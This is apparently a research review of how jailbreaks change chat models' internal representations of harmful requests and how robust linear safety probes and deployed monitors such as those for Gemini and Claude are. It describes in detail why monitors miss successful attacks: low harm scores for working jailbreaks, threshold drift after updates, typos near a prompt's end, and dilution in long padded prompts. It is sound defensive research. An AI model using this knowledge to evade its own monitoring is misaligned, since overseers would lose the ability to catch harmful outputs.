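A model with fewer dimensions might be safer if having many dimensions gives an attacker more directions to exploit. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* tests this by forcing the activations of chat models through a bottleneck with about half the usual number of dimensions. The researchers then steered the models away from refusing harmful requests and compared them with unmodified models and with models given the same extra training but no bottleneck.

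| Model | Refusals without steering | Refusals under steering: unmodified | Extra training only | Extra training and bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 97% | 3% | 55% | 95% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 92% | 41% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 99% | 11% | 8% | 23% |

The bottleneck helped two models a lot but Qwen2 only a little. A second method, using random projections inside the attention layers, protected all three models, but the Llama version then did very badly on maths problems and other tasks unlike its training data.

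The paper's explanation is that harmful and harmless requests stop being linearly separable in the smaller space. Its evidence is that they no longer form distinct groups on a two-dimensional PCA map, but as noted earlier, such a map can hide a linear separation. Capacity theory gives another reason for doubt, because N_crit cannot exceed the number of prompts. A few hundred requests that are separable in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would therefore almost certainly stay separable after a random projection to 2,048. The bottleneck is trained rather than random, so it could have discarded the direction that separates the classes. But the model still has to distinguish harmful requests somehow. A probe fitted to all 2,048 dimensions would test the claim directly.

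This intervention shrinks the space around the clouds but not necessarily the clouds themselves, and the results provide little evidence about whether a low *D* helps or harms refusal.

### Prediction 5

None of these experiments tests Prediction 5, that very compact harmful clouds generalise poorly, because none measured *D* or Ψ, and none compared matched models on a category of harm missing from their training.

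The results of Zhang and colleagues come closest. Their models learned to refuse from one dataset and were tested on another, AdvBench. Those trained on fixed refusals did worse even before any further training. This could be because uniform answers encourage a model to rely on narrow features, or because prompt-specific answers teach it more about why requests are harmful. The experiment did not equalise the models' performance on familiar requests, and AdvBench shares many kinds of harm with the training sets.

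The experiment proposed for Prediction 5 requires different versions of a model, which the method Labunets used could produce. Researchers would train each version on the same harmful requests, with more varied refusals for some versions than for others, and check whether the variety raises *D* and Ψ. If the variety changes only the stable rank, the experiment provides no evidence about compression.

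The token at which the clouds are measured would matter. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the harmfulness direction varies between categories of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A model could therefore recognise each kind of harm differently but use a common mechanism to refuse. If so, it would fail to refuse an unfamiliar kind of harm because it didn't recognise it. At the last formatting token, where activations reflect the coming reply, a compact cloud may show only that the model gives similar refusals. The last token of the user's request is a better place to look for the over-compression that Chou and colleagues found in vision networks.

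## What jailbreak prompts do to the geometry

Under Prediction 4, a jailbreak can succeed in two ways. It can make the representations of harmful and harmless requests overlap, or it can shift the harmful ones so that the model's existing readout misses them but a new readout could still separate them. To tell these apart, a study has to fit a new readout to jailbroken requests, test it on held-out ones, and put the same jailbreak text around harmless requests. Most studies have instead measured movement along a direction fitted to ordinary requests.

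### Movement towards harmless requests

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) measured this movement in four chat models. They recorded final-layer activations at the last token of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and used PCA to reduce the activations to two dimensions. They then measured jailbreak attempts along the line from the centre of the harmful prompts to the centre of the harmless ones.

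They tried three types of attack on 100 AdvBench requests. One appends a string of tokens chosen by an optimiser, one evolves the wording through repeated mutation and selection, and one uses another language model to rewrite the request. The table converts their distances into percentages, with the harmful centre at 0% and the harmless centre at 100%.

| Model | Before attack | Appended string: failed / succeeded | Evolved wording: failed / succeeded | Rewritten request: failed / succeeded |
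|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6% | 20% / 50% | 17% / 49% | 59% / 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1% | 17% / 53% | 35% / 51% | 55% / 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28% | 45% / 48% | 41% / 53% | 61% / 64% |
| Gemma-7B | 10% | 49% / 52% | 23% / 45% | 57% / 55% |

Successful attacks moved further along this line than failed ones in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But in every model, failed rewrites moved further than successful attacks of the other two types, so position on the line does not determine success by itself. This may be partly because Lin and colleagues counted off-topic answers as failures, and a rewrite that loses the harmful intent should end up near the harmless prompts.

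They also found some evidence that the movement helps cause jailbreaks to succeed. When they made the appended-string attack optimise for movement along the line, its success rate on Llama-2-13B rose from 26% to 62%.

The results cannot show whether the clouds overlapped. In Llama-2-7B, the two dimensions captured only half of the variance, and the clouds may have stayed apart in the other dimensions. The choice of layer also matters because the final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so its activations near the end of a prompt partly reflect the coming reply. A request that the model is about to answer will look somewhat like a harmless one there almost by definition.

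*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, used the middle layers instead. It covers 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four older chat models. The researchers had ChatGPT make a harmless version of each harmful request while keeping most of its words, which avoids much of the problem with mismatched datasets. They then took the difference between the two class means at the end of the instruction as a harmfulness direction.

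Successful jailbreaks generally lowered the activations' cosine similarity with this direction, most in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT 7B. But the jailbreaks that caused larger drops were not consistently more successful. The largest drops came from two jailbreaks that hide the request among harmless writing tasks, and one worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play jailbreak caused a smaller drop in Qwen1.5 14B and worked 97% of the time. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to succeed while much of the harm signal remains.

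The researchers also averaged the shift that each jailbreak type caused and subtracted that average from the activations of successful jailbreaks of the same type and other types. This cut the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the shift, while random vectors of the same length left it at 57% to 71%.

This result fits both halves of Prediction 4. In the toy example, both jailbreaks were constant shifts, and subtracting either one would return the harmful requests to where they started. The jailbreaks differed in whether the shifted requests landed among the harmless ones. To test for this, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* would have needed to add the jailbreak text to harmless requests, subtract the same shift, and check whether the model still answered them.

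### A harm score that ranks attacks the wrong way round

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, wrapped harmful and harmless goals in the same jailbreak text. They took 100 goals of each kind from JailbreakBench, presented each with and without a wrapper from one of five families, and generated answers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Their harm score comes from attention, not residual-stream activations. They insert a few fixed tokens near the start of the prompt, measure how strongly the last token attends to them, and feed these measurements to a decision-tree classifier trained on other prompts. The score is therefore only indirect evidence about the clouds, although four other internal signals gave similar results.

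With wrapping, 27% of harmful goals drew a harmful answer, compared with 5% without it. Luo and colleagues' reported effects imply that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale and raised that of harmless requests by about 0.03. The gap between the classes' average scores narrowed from 0.65 to 0.39, and the AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. The wrappers moved harmful requests towards harmless ones along this readout, but the classes remained partly distinct.

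Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the 27 successful attacks tended to score lower than the 73 failures. As a predictor of success, the score had an AUROC of 0.220, well below chance. A filter set to flag about 6% of harmless prompts flagged 42% of the failed attacks but only 15% of the successful ones.

A model that refuses what it recognises as harmful will mostly answer the requests whose harm it recognises least, so a successful attack can be dangerous and still have a low harm score. The finding therefore agrees with the two earlier studies about where successful attacks lie, but it contradicts the assumption that a detector validated on harmful and harmless prompts will catch the attacks that work. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, a failed attack outscored a random wrapped harmless request about 87% of the time, while a successful attack did so only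 about 63% of the time.

Among goals that the model refused without a wrapper, the score after wrapping again predicted success much better than the change in score caused by wrapping, which did hardly better than chance. The few harmful requests that the model answered without a wrapper also had low scores. Some goals may have looked mild from the start, although the reversal remained when the researchers controlled for the unwrapped score and the wrapper family.

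Luo and colleagues then used the same internal features to fit a new readout that predicts which wrapped harmful requests will succeed. Its AUROC was 0.930, or 0.875 on a wrapper family left out of training. Part of this performance is easy to achieve, since the wrapper families' success rates alone gave an AUROC of about 0.77. Still, the internal features contain information about success before the reply begins. This result does not settle Prediction 4, because the readout separates successful from failed attacks rather than harmful from harmless requests.

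The sample is small, and automated judges decided what counted as success. A second judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, but the harm score's AUROC stayed at 0.220. The researchers also computed the score on three models and compared each version with the outcomes on all three. The ranking was clearly reversed in six of the nine combinations and clearly in the expected direction in none. Scores were least informative about Mistral, which answered 68% of harmful requests even without a wrapper.

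Harmful and harmless prompts came closest to overlapping completely in a separate test with encoded text. When the researchers encoded both kinds of prompt, with base64 or a letter-substitution cipher, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, it was 0.85 to 0.89, because the score could reflect the encoding itself. The readout was fixed in both cases, so a new one might still separate harmful from harmless prompts.

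### Refitting the readout

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, came closest to a proper test of Prediction 4. They rewrote AdvBench requests as harmless ones with similar wording, applied the same disguises to both versions, and trained new linear probes on the last prompt token at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One disguise splits the request into pieces for the model to reassemble, and the other presents it as a coding task.

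The probes were almost perfect on undisguised requests. On disguised ones, their accuracy fell to roughly 80%, a tenfold increase in the error rate. If the classes follow bell curves of equal width, the disguises reduced the distance between their averages from about 4.1 standard deviations to 1.7. That still left enough information for a new readout to do far better than guessing.

The 80% figure may understate how much information was left. The probes trained on only 10% of the data, and AdvBench has 520 requests, so each probe learned from at most about 50 pairs in a space of 4,096 dimensions. That was enough to find the strong signal in undisguised requests, but a weaker signal takes more examples. Low capacity could produce the same pattern, as the BERT classifiers with little training data showed. Repeating the test with more training data would show how much of the lost accuracy reflects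 overlap.

### Fading separability during the reply

Zhang and colleagues collected harmful and harmless replies to prompts disguised with three types of attack, and trained a separate probe for each layer and token position to tell them apart. In the original models, separability declined as the replies continued, with probe accuracy falling after the point where the reply began to give harmful details. This happened even though a harmful answer is usually more explicit than the disguised request, and so gives the model more evidence of harm.

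The explanation may be the same as for finished results in the logic task. Partway through a harmful answer, a model may have little need for a clear harm signal at the current token. It could still retrieve the information from earlier tokens, which probes applied to one token at a time would miss.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to steer its activations towards those of harmless replies, even after a harmful beginning. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to separate, and the success rate of the coding disguise fell from 90% to 0%. When they removed either of two parts of the training objective, separability dropped and all three attacks they tried became more successful. Separability and robustness changed together, but the training acted on both the activations and the replies, so the experiment cannot show that one caused the other.

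### Attacks spread over several messages

In a multi-turn conversation, an attacker can approach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three automated attacks of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They fitted harmfulness directions to conversations of up to ten turns about 100 harmful and 100 harmless JailbreakBench goals, then tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another dataset.

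Harmful conversations became easier to separate from harmless ones as they went on, especially in the middle and late layers. Separation was best when the model saw the whole conversation, and generally worse when it saw only the latest message or the conversation merged into a single message. The researchers conclude that these attacks do not succeed by hiding harm from the model.

The rising AUROC is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The researchers acknowledge that later messages in an attack tend to be more explicit, so separation could improve regardless of what the attack did to the model's representation of harm. The harmful conversations were also attacks, while the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues, so a direction could partly detect the difference in style.

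Directions fitted to the final messages of attacks separated the classes better than directions fitted to single requests. This result bears more directly on Prediction 4. We would expect it if the attacks made an old readout miss harmful requests without erasing the information about harm.

Husieva and Alvarez also found that the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the directions that separated successful attacks from failed ones. They measured the harmfulness directions at the last token of the attacker's message and the attack-success directions at the formatting token after it. A direction can rotate between token positions even when its meaning stays the same, so some of the misalignment may come from measuring them at different tokens.

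### Loops and spread

An attack could also change a cloud's shape. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied this with persistent homology, a method from topology. The method draws a line between any two points within a chosen distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, separate points join into larger pieces, and loops appear and later fill in. For example, the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop at a distance of 1, and the loop fills in at about 1.41, when the diagonals connect.

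The study covers six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Its main attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document that the model reads for a user. For each layer, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 activations from clean prompts and 64 from attacked ones. The attacked activations connected at larger distances and generally formed fewer but longer-lasting loops, though the number of loops didn't change consistently in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

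The paper calls this "topological compression", but the points were further apart, so the term does not mean a smaller radius or dimension. If every point were twice as far from the origin, the points would connect into one cloud at twice the distance, but N_crit would stay the same. The points may also have spread out simply because each attacked prompt contains a hidden second task, and these tasks vary.

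The attacks also did not make the clouds overlap. In Mistral 7B, a simple linear classifier distinguished individual attacked prompts from clean ones with at least 99.5% accuracy at all five layers tested. Classification with the topological features reached 100%, but it was done on whole samples of 4,096 activations, which is much easier.

A further analysis divided the attacked prompts by whether the model carried out, ignored or refused the hidden instructions. In the middle layers, activations for prompts whose instructions were carried out or ignored varied locally in more directions than those for clean prompts, while activations for refused ones fell into a more compressed region. This partly supports the idea behind Prediction 2 that a model represents requests more similarly when it is about to refuse them. However, the evidence comes from prompt injection, and the measure compares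 neighbouring activations without estimating the effective dimension of a whole class.

### Differences between types of attack

Across the four models in the first table, successful attacks moved further than failed ones by an average of 18 percentage points for appended strings and 21 for evolved wording, but only 3 for rewritten requests. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with their harm score on Llama-3.1-8B. In the table below, a value under 0.5 means successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones.

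| Type of attack | Requests | AUROC for success, first judge | AUROC for success, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended string | 100 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Evolved wording | 100 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting by another model | 100 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Rewriting with a branching search | 50 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Strategies developed by an AI agent | 50 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Many random variations | 200 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
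| Many examples of compliance | 200 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The two methods with the clearest difference in movement also show the clearest reversal here. A rewrite can fail because it loses the harmful content, which would lower the scores of failures as well as successes. The differences are uncertain because the rows share many requests and the judges disagree about several of them.

With random variations, the first judge counted 94% of requests as successfully attacked and the second only 26%. An attacker who makes enough attempts may succeed partly by chance, and the geometry of the prompt would then explain less of that success.

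### Prediction 4

The evidence falls between the two outcomes in Prediction 4, a shift and a complete overlap. The disguises in *Align in Depth* brought harmful and harmless requests closer together, and a new readout recovered much, but not all, of the distinction. The multi-turn attacks look more like a shift past an old readout. Complete overlap remains unproven, even for encoded text. The evidence therefore modestly supports the expectation that shifts would be more common than overlaps, but the prediction should have allowed for a partial loss of separability.

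Some jailbreaks may fit neither outcome. The role-play that worked 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B left much of the harm signal in place. This would count against the prediction if the activations also stayed on the refusing side of the model's own readout, but the harm signal doesn't establish that, because the harmfulness direction may differ from that readout.

Measuring N_crit on disguised pairs would show how much of the structure that helps a linear readout survives the disguise.

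### Why aligned models may stay vulnerable

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, whether it refuses must depend on something besides harm. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) turns this idea into a theory that treats the input as continuous vectors, which an attacker can change slightly in any direction. Some directions change how harmful the model represents the request to be, and the rest leave its harmful meaning intact.

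Let **g** be the direction in the input that most increases the model's tendency to answer. If harmful meaning depends on a single direction **u** of length 1, then the refusal-escape direction is the part of **g** that has nothing to do with **u**:

**r** = **g** − (**g**·**u**)**u**

Suppose an input is described by two numbers, *a* and *b*. The model's perceived harm depends only on *a*, and its tendency to answer is 0.5*b* − *a*. Then **g** = (−1, 0.5), **u** = (1, 0) and **r** = (0, 0.5). Raising *b* by 4 adds 2 to the tendency to answer without changing perceived harm. A model has no refusal-escape direction only if its refusal depends solely on perceived harm.

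Chen and colleagues prove that removing every refusal-escape direction can conflict with being useful. The proof assumes that the relevant quantities are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Two analytic functions that agree throughout any small region agree everywhere on the connected region where they are defined. If removing all the directions requires the attention and MLP layers to follow one function exactly on harmful inputs, they must follow it on harmless inputs too, even when good answers to harmless requests would require a different function.

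The theorem covers only the exact case. An analytic function can stay extremely close to one target in one region and to a different target in another, so a model might shrink its refusal-escape directions to a negligible size and remain useful. The theory also assumes the attacker can make arbitrarily small changes to the input, whereas a real attacker has to choose whole tokens. It explains how a vulnerability could persist but doesn't give a minimum size for it.

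The experiments cover five models and five types of attack, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. Chen and colleagues gradually blended each harmful prompt into its jailbreak version and found that almost all of the shift towards answering ran along the refusal-escape direction. But they represented harmful meaning by a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and most changes to a prompt would be nearly perpendicular to any such direction. They also derived the direction for harmful meaning from the model's tendency to answer, without checking separately that it tracked harm.

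Many of the blended prompts succeeded within the first 5% of the path. This fits Prediction 3 better, since it suggests that small shifts in the right direction can end refusal.

### Does geometry forecast attack success?

If geometry causes some of a model's vulnerability, models with different geometry should differ in how easy they are to attack successfully. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a geometric score for more than 40 models with each model's average result on 21 sets of safety tests, which had more than 7,000 test cases in total.

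The score is calculated from a model's activations just before each reply in a conversation. It uses the angle at which a new conversation moves away from the main directions in which activations vary during harmless conversations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, measures how much the angles in jailbreak conversations differ from those in harmless ones. The final score combines this comparison with others based on plain harmful requests and on jailbreak conversations in which a standard refusal replaces the model's reply.

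According to *N-GLARE*, the score ranked models much as the safety tests did, both within families and overall, using less than 1% of the resources. Agreement weakened slightly as the researchers added more models. The comparisons within families are useful because a score could otherwise do well just by reflecting which developer made each model. But some of the models are versions of one another with safety training strengthened or removed, and these are probably easy to rank. The fair baseline would be a measure that uses similarly few resources, such as how often each model refuses plain harmful requests.

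The score may also reflect wording, since conversations with a standard refusal contain different words from those without one, and this alone could separate their activations. In one supporting result, a classifier that compared early, middle and late stages of a jailbreak in pairs was 85% to 97% accurate on safety-trained Llama models, but only about 33% accurate after safety training was removed. The lower figure is odd because guessing between two equally common stages would give 50%.

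When the researchers trained models to be more or less safe, the geometry often changed before the refusal rate did. In one comparison, it changed first in 74% of the runs that strengthened safety. It did not tend to change before the rate of unsafe answers, which it led in 45% of those runs and followed in 48%.

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) used another kind of geometry, in which each point is a whole model. They collected responses from 82 models by 24 providers and turned each response into a vector with a separate text-embedding model. Two models are close together if they respond similarly to the same prompts. The prediction experiments used 79 of the models and a pool of 2,622 prompts.

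The researchers repeatedly chose 50 models at random for training and predicted the attack success rates of the other 29 from a small sample of responses. In their best-known result, they used 50 prompts, about 2% of the full set, to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25.

The geometry accounts for only part of that figure. The method that reached 0.94 combined a model's position with its measured attack success rate on the 50 prompts, and gave the measured rate 84% of the weight on average. The position alone scored 0.87, and it helped most with five prompts or fewer, too few to measure the success rate reliably. With five prompts, a standard method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability from its answers, predicted the success rate with an average error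 of 0.125. Adding the geometry and the measured rate cut the error to 0.108.

Model family is an important confound here too, because random splits usually put models from the same provider in both the training and test sets. Helm and colleagues therefore included a baseline that predicts a model's success rate from the average of other models from the same provider, and their combined method beat it with five prompts. Holding out entire providers would be a stricter test. The success rates also depend on the judge. The main judge counted any reply of at least ten characters without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

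Responses to harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as responses to prompts from a typical harmful category. This suggests the method picks up a model's general style or training history more than its handling of harm.

None of this tests manifold capacity. Two models could give identical responses even if their activations formed very different clouds. For example, stretching a model's activations tenfold along some direction and reversing the stretch before the next calculation wouldn't change its responses. But it could change N_crit, because random projections of the stretched clouds could overlap more or less often.

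## How robust linear safety probes are

Google has built probes into Gemini, and Anthropic has tested them on live traffic. A probe used this way has a fixed threshold, often chosen to flag 1% of harmless requests. That threshold has to keep working as the prompts and sometimes the model change, and as some users try to get past the probe, so near-perfect separation on familiar prompts is not enough.

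AUROC measures how well a probe ranks inputs, so it doesn't show how well the probe works at a particular threshold. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, still prefer it because they argue that ranking is what matters in monitoring and that no threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. Ranking is enough if staff review the 100 highest-scoring conversations each day. But a probe that blocks requests by itself needs a threshold, even if thresholds are unstable.

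### How scores move

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve for each class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages are 3 apart. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests then catches 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens if the activations change but the probe and threshold do not. The last column gives the detection rate after resetting the threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests again.

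| Change | AUROC | Harmless flagged | Harmful caught | Caught after re-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| Direction between the classes rotates by 35° | 0.959 | 2.0% | 66% | 55% |
| Spread of both classes grows by 30% | 0.949 | 3.7% | 70% | 49% |

A displacement changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and a new threshold fully restores the probe's accuracy. A 35° rotation reduces the distance between the class averages along the probe's direction to 82% (cos 35°) of its original value. The table assumes that the classes are round clouds that rotate about the point midway between them. Added spread makes the two classes overlap more. After a rotation or added spread, a new threshold can correct the false alarms, but the probe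 then misses more harmful requests.

### New versions of a model

To study rotation, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on four base models with XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words. It then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model.

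The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the base models, AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931.

In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts from the rotation. A probe's score changes only with movement along its weight vector, so part of the rotation may have been in directions that did not affect the scores. The estimates are rough because they come from eight overlapping splits of 450 prompts. The chat models showed no consistent pattern. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so there is no sign that distillation disturbs safety in particular.

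After a model is updated, a probe can rank prompts about as well as before, yet its old threshold can flag a very different share of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes and thresholds and ran 18 tests on 16 updates of public models. The share of harmless prompts flagged changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of the tests, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

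In the worst case, going from the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 to the instruction-tuned version raised false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the harmless scores followed a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause this. When the instruction-tuned model was updated from v0.1 to v0.2, detection fell from 74% to 37%, and false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate. These figures are very close to the row of the table in which all scores fall by 1.

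Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their average. The two changes together accounted for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 further measurements, but in only 17 of the 22 where the rate had changed substantially. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts required no new labels and brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the first nine tests.

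*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning often makes frozen probes unreliable, whereas quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, mostly does not. It recommends a different repair, which uses unlabelled text to map the new model's activations back onto the old model's. This worked on every probe that needed it, but success was measured by AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks examples. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair, the ranking held, but the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 of 27 with the other.

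As with jailbreaks, a capacity measurement could miss the same problem if researchers recomputed the midpoint between the clouds for the new model.

### New kinds of prompt

In the transfer study, the probes' performance fell more on new prompts than on new models. At the threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the base models' probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. AUROC also fell, to between 0.67 and 0.84, so changing the threshold could not have restored the earlier performance.

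The false-alarm rate of 29% to 42% mentioned earlier also comes from OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound harmful. For ordinary instructions, the rate was at most 3%. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding prompts. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. On OR-Bench, the difference was 0.03 to 0.20, which suggests that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

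More varied training data does not remove the problem. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from 29 datasets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in test data from the same datasets. The paper then left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on it. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts, the probe caught an average of 38.9% of the malicious ones, even with the threshold reset for each dataset.

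### Typing errors

In their main experiment, David and colleagues tested how ordinary typing errors affect a probe that detects malicious prompts. They made up to five small edits to each prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key, adding a stray capital or replacing a question mark with a full stop, and changed 3.3 characters on average. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious prompts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many.

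The two measures agree better than they seem to, because AUROC falls only slightly near its maximum even when separation drops substantially. If each class's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.998 means the class averages are 4.1 standard deviations apart, and 0.9925 means they are 3.4 apart. At a 1% false alarm rate, those distances imply detection rates of 96% and 87%, close to the measured ones.

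At a mistyped token, the activation kept its length but turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer. A turn of 45 degrees displaces an activation by 77% of its length. The effect faded to below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so for a probe that uses only the last token, errors near the end of a message matter most. A typo ten tokens earlier turned the last token's activation by 4.7 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a slash turned it by 26.4 degrees, not far below the 34.6 degrees between two different prompts.

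Each prompt has different errors in different places, so the displacement varies between prompts and probably spreads out the scores. That would explain why David and colleagues could not restore the original performance by moving the threshold.

They also compared probes that use different tokens. The table shows the change in detection at 1% false alarms, in percentage points.

| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | Errors in every second word |
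|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of a few bad ones, but it doesn't help when errors are spread through the whole message. Probes that learn which tokens to use worked in both cases.

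The best repair for the last-token probe relied on the effect fading quickly. David and colleagues added about 30 fixed tokens after the user's message, took the activation at the last of them, and discarded them before the model replied. A probe retrained at that point caught 99.3% of malicious prompts that had no typing errors and 98.7% of those that did. Adding typing errors to the training data instead brought detection to only 93.8%. The extra tokens took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request, and 71 to 135 milliseconds when the system processed 32 at once.

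### Long prompts, conversations and jailbreaks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and synthetic conversations, but the tests included prompts padded with code to up to a million tokens. This table compares five of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to do the same job. All columns but the last give the share of attacks missed.

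| Classifier | Short | Long | Conversations | Known jailbreaks | New jailbreaks | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
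| Attention, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works poorly on long prompts because the harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. A harmful request of 100 tokens among 900,000 tokens of harmless code gets about 0.01% of the weight in the average. Using the highest token score instead avoids this, but then any single token can raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would still trigger an alarm 59% of the time.

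The ten-token window is a compromise between the two. It did almost as well on long prompts as the probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train as a probe trained on short prompts. Conversations and jailbreaks remained difficult. The window probe missed 42.5% of the new jailbreaks, in which another model hid each attack in a story.

A probe can also act as a first filter for a language model. When the researchers used the window probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty in this comparison was large. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but the researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

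### False alarms from single words

Probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens have trouble with expert conversations, because a few such tokens can decide the outcome when, for example, a biologist mentions a dangerous pathogen in an innocent question. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and bases the decision on the eight highest-scoring windows. It also penalises the probe during training if its scores vary sharply within a harmless conversation.

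At a 1% false-alarm rate, this method raised detection by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives. AUROC was already 0.974, and the method removed 31% of the remaining error. The requirement for several high-scoring windows is weaker than it sounds because, by the published formula, neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight such windows can all come from one short passage. The penalty may partly compensate for this overlap.

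Probes for detecting requests about chemical weapons worked better on MLP outputs than on the residual stream in all three models, by 7 to 12 points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. Long professional discussions full of technical terms still caused false alarms. In a broader test of high-stakes conversations, a fine-tuned language model clearly outperformed the probe.

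### Probes in deployed systems

In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, while adding almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system built around such a probe, designed to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Because a high probe score leads only to a second check, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low.

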